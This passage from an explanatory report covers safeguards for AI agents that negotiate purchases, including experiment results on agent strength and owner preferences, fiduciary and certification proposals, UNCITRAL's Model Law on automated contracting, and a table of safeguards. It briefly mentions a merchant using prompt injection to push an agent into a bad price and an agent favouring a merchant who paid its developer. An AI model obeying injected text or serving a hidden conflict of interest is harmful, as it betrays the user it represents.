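In this market, agents with ruthless instructions scored only 0.02 higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 1, Colliander reports, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus raised scores by about six times as much. A rule against ruthless tactics would therefore have made little difference to these owners' results, and it would have done little to protect someone with a weak agent from someone with a strong one.

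Knowing what the owner wanted was a larger problem. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports that each agent in the experiment interviewed its owner for about five minutes. The agents then ranked pairs of books in the same order as their owners 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. Neither a price cap nor a better counterpart model would catch this kind of mistake.

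The researchers suggest that agents may need certification, as human brokers and advisers do, and a test of whether they have understood their clients. For example, an agent buying steel for a shop could rank a dozen sample contracts, and the shop's owner could correct the ranking before the agent talks to any merchant.

An issue brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, proposes that the law treat companies that develop or deploy agents as fiduciaries, especially in high-stakes settings. These companies would have to act in their users' best interests, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. This would address an agent that favoured a merchant because the merchant paid the agent's developer. It would do less to prevent unintentional mistakes, since an agent acting in its user's interests can still misjudge a merchant.

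### Who bears the cost of an unexpected deal?

If every other safeguard fails, the shop may want to get out of the contract. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can adopt or adapt. It covers programs that follow fixed rules and programs whose outputs can vary, so it applies to classical BDI agents and language-model ones.

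Its basic rules don't help a principal who regrets a contract. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute automated messages. Without an agreement, a message is attributed to whoever used the system to send it, even if the result was unexpected. The shop therefore can't avoid responsibility just by blaming its agent.

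Article 8 offers a limited way out. The merchant can't rely on an action by the shop's agent if two conditions hold:

- The shop could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The merchant knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it.

Suppose the merchant normally charges €940 a tonne and the shop's agent accepts €9,400 because of a misplaced decimal point. The merchant should realise that something has gone wrong, so the shop would have a strong case. If the agent pays €955 when the merchant would have taken €885, the price looks normal, and Article 8 would probably not help.

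Manipulation is an intermediate case. If the merchant used a prompt injection to make the agent accept a terrible price, the merchant would struggle to deny knowing that the shop didn't expect this. It might still argue that the shop should have expected it, since researchers have publicly described such attacks. The shop might do better to rely on ordinary fraud law, which the Model Law leaves in place.

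An agent's design could also affect the outcome. UNCITRAL's guide lists information about how a system works as possibly relevant to what its user could have expected, but adds that the user might not understand it. A classical BDI agent's readable rules help the shop find mistakes beforehand, but they could make it harder for the shop to claim afterwards that the agent's decision was a surprise.

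Article 8 is optional even for countries that adopt the rest of the law, and the parties can agree on different terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are working with UNCITRAL to draft standard clauses for businesses, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. A shop that wants certainty could agree with its merchant beforehand that no acceptance by its agent is binding until a named person confirms it.

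### Matching safeguards to failures

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits and profit checks | Deals outside the mandate, including many loss-making ones | Poor deals within the limits; false figures | Simulated sales to difficult buyers |
| Signed permissions | Impostors and agents that exceed their authority | Bad deals that the permission covers | Recommended practice |
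| Information checklist | Bargaining before the agent has enough of the basic facts | False or outdated answers | Worked examples |
| Human approval | Terms that a reviewer can see are wrong | Mistakes hidden in the agent's evidence; overload | Designs; in the e-commerce test, code stood in for people |
| Conditional value at risk | Small risks of very large losses | Losses the agent doesn't foresee | 200 simulated 6G negotiations |
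| Referral when the agent is unsure | Mistakes the agent has doubts about | Confident mistakes and successful lies | Weakened by tests of one model's confidence |
| Neutral intermediary | Missed gains for both sides | A bad price already agreed | 75 pairs of people |
| Duties and certification | Conflicts of interest; misunderstanding the principal | Honest mistakes about the counterpart | Proposals |
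| Law on unexpected actions | Deals the counterpart should have known were mistakes | Ordinary overpayment | Model law with an optional article |
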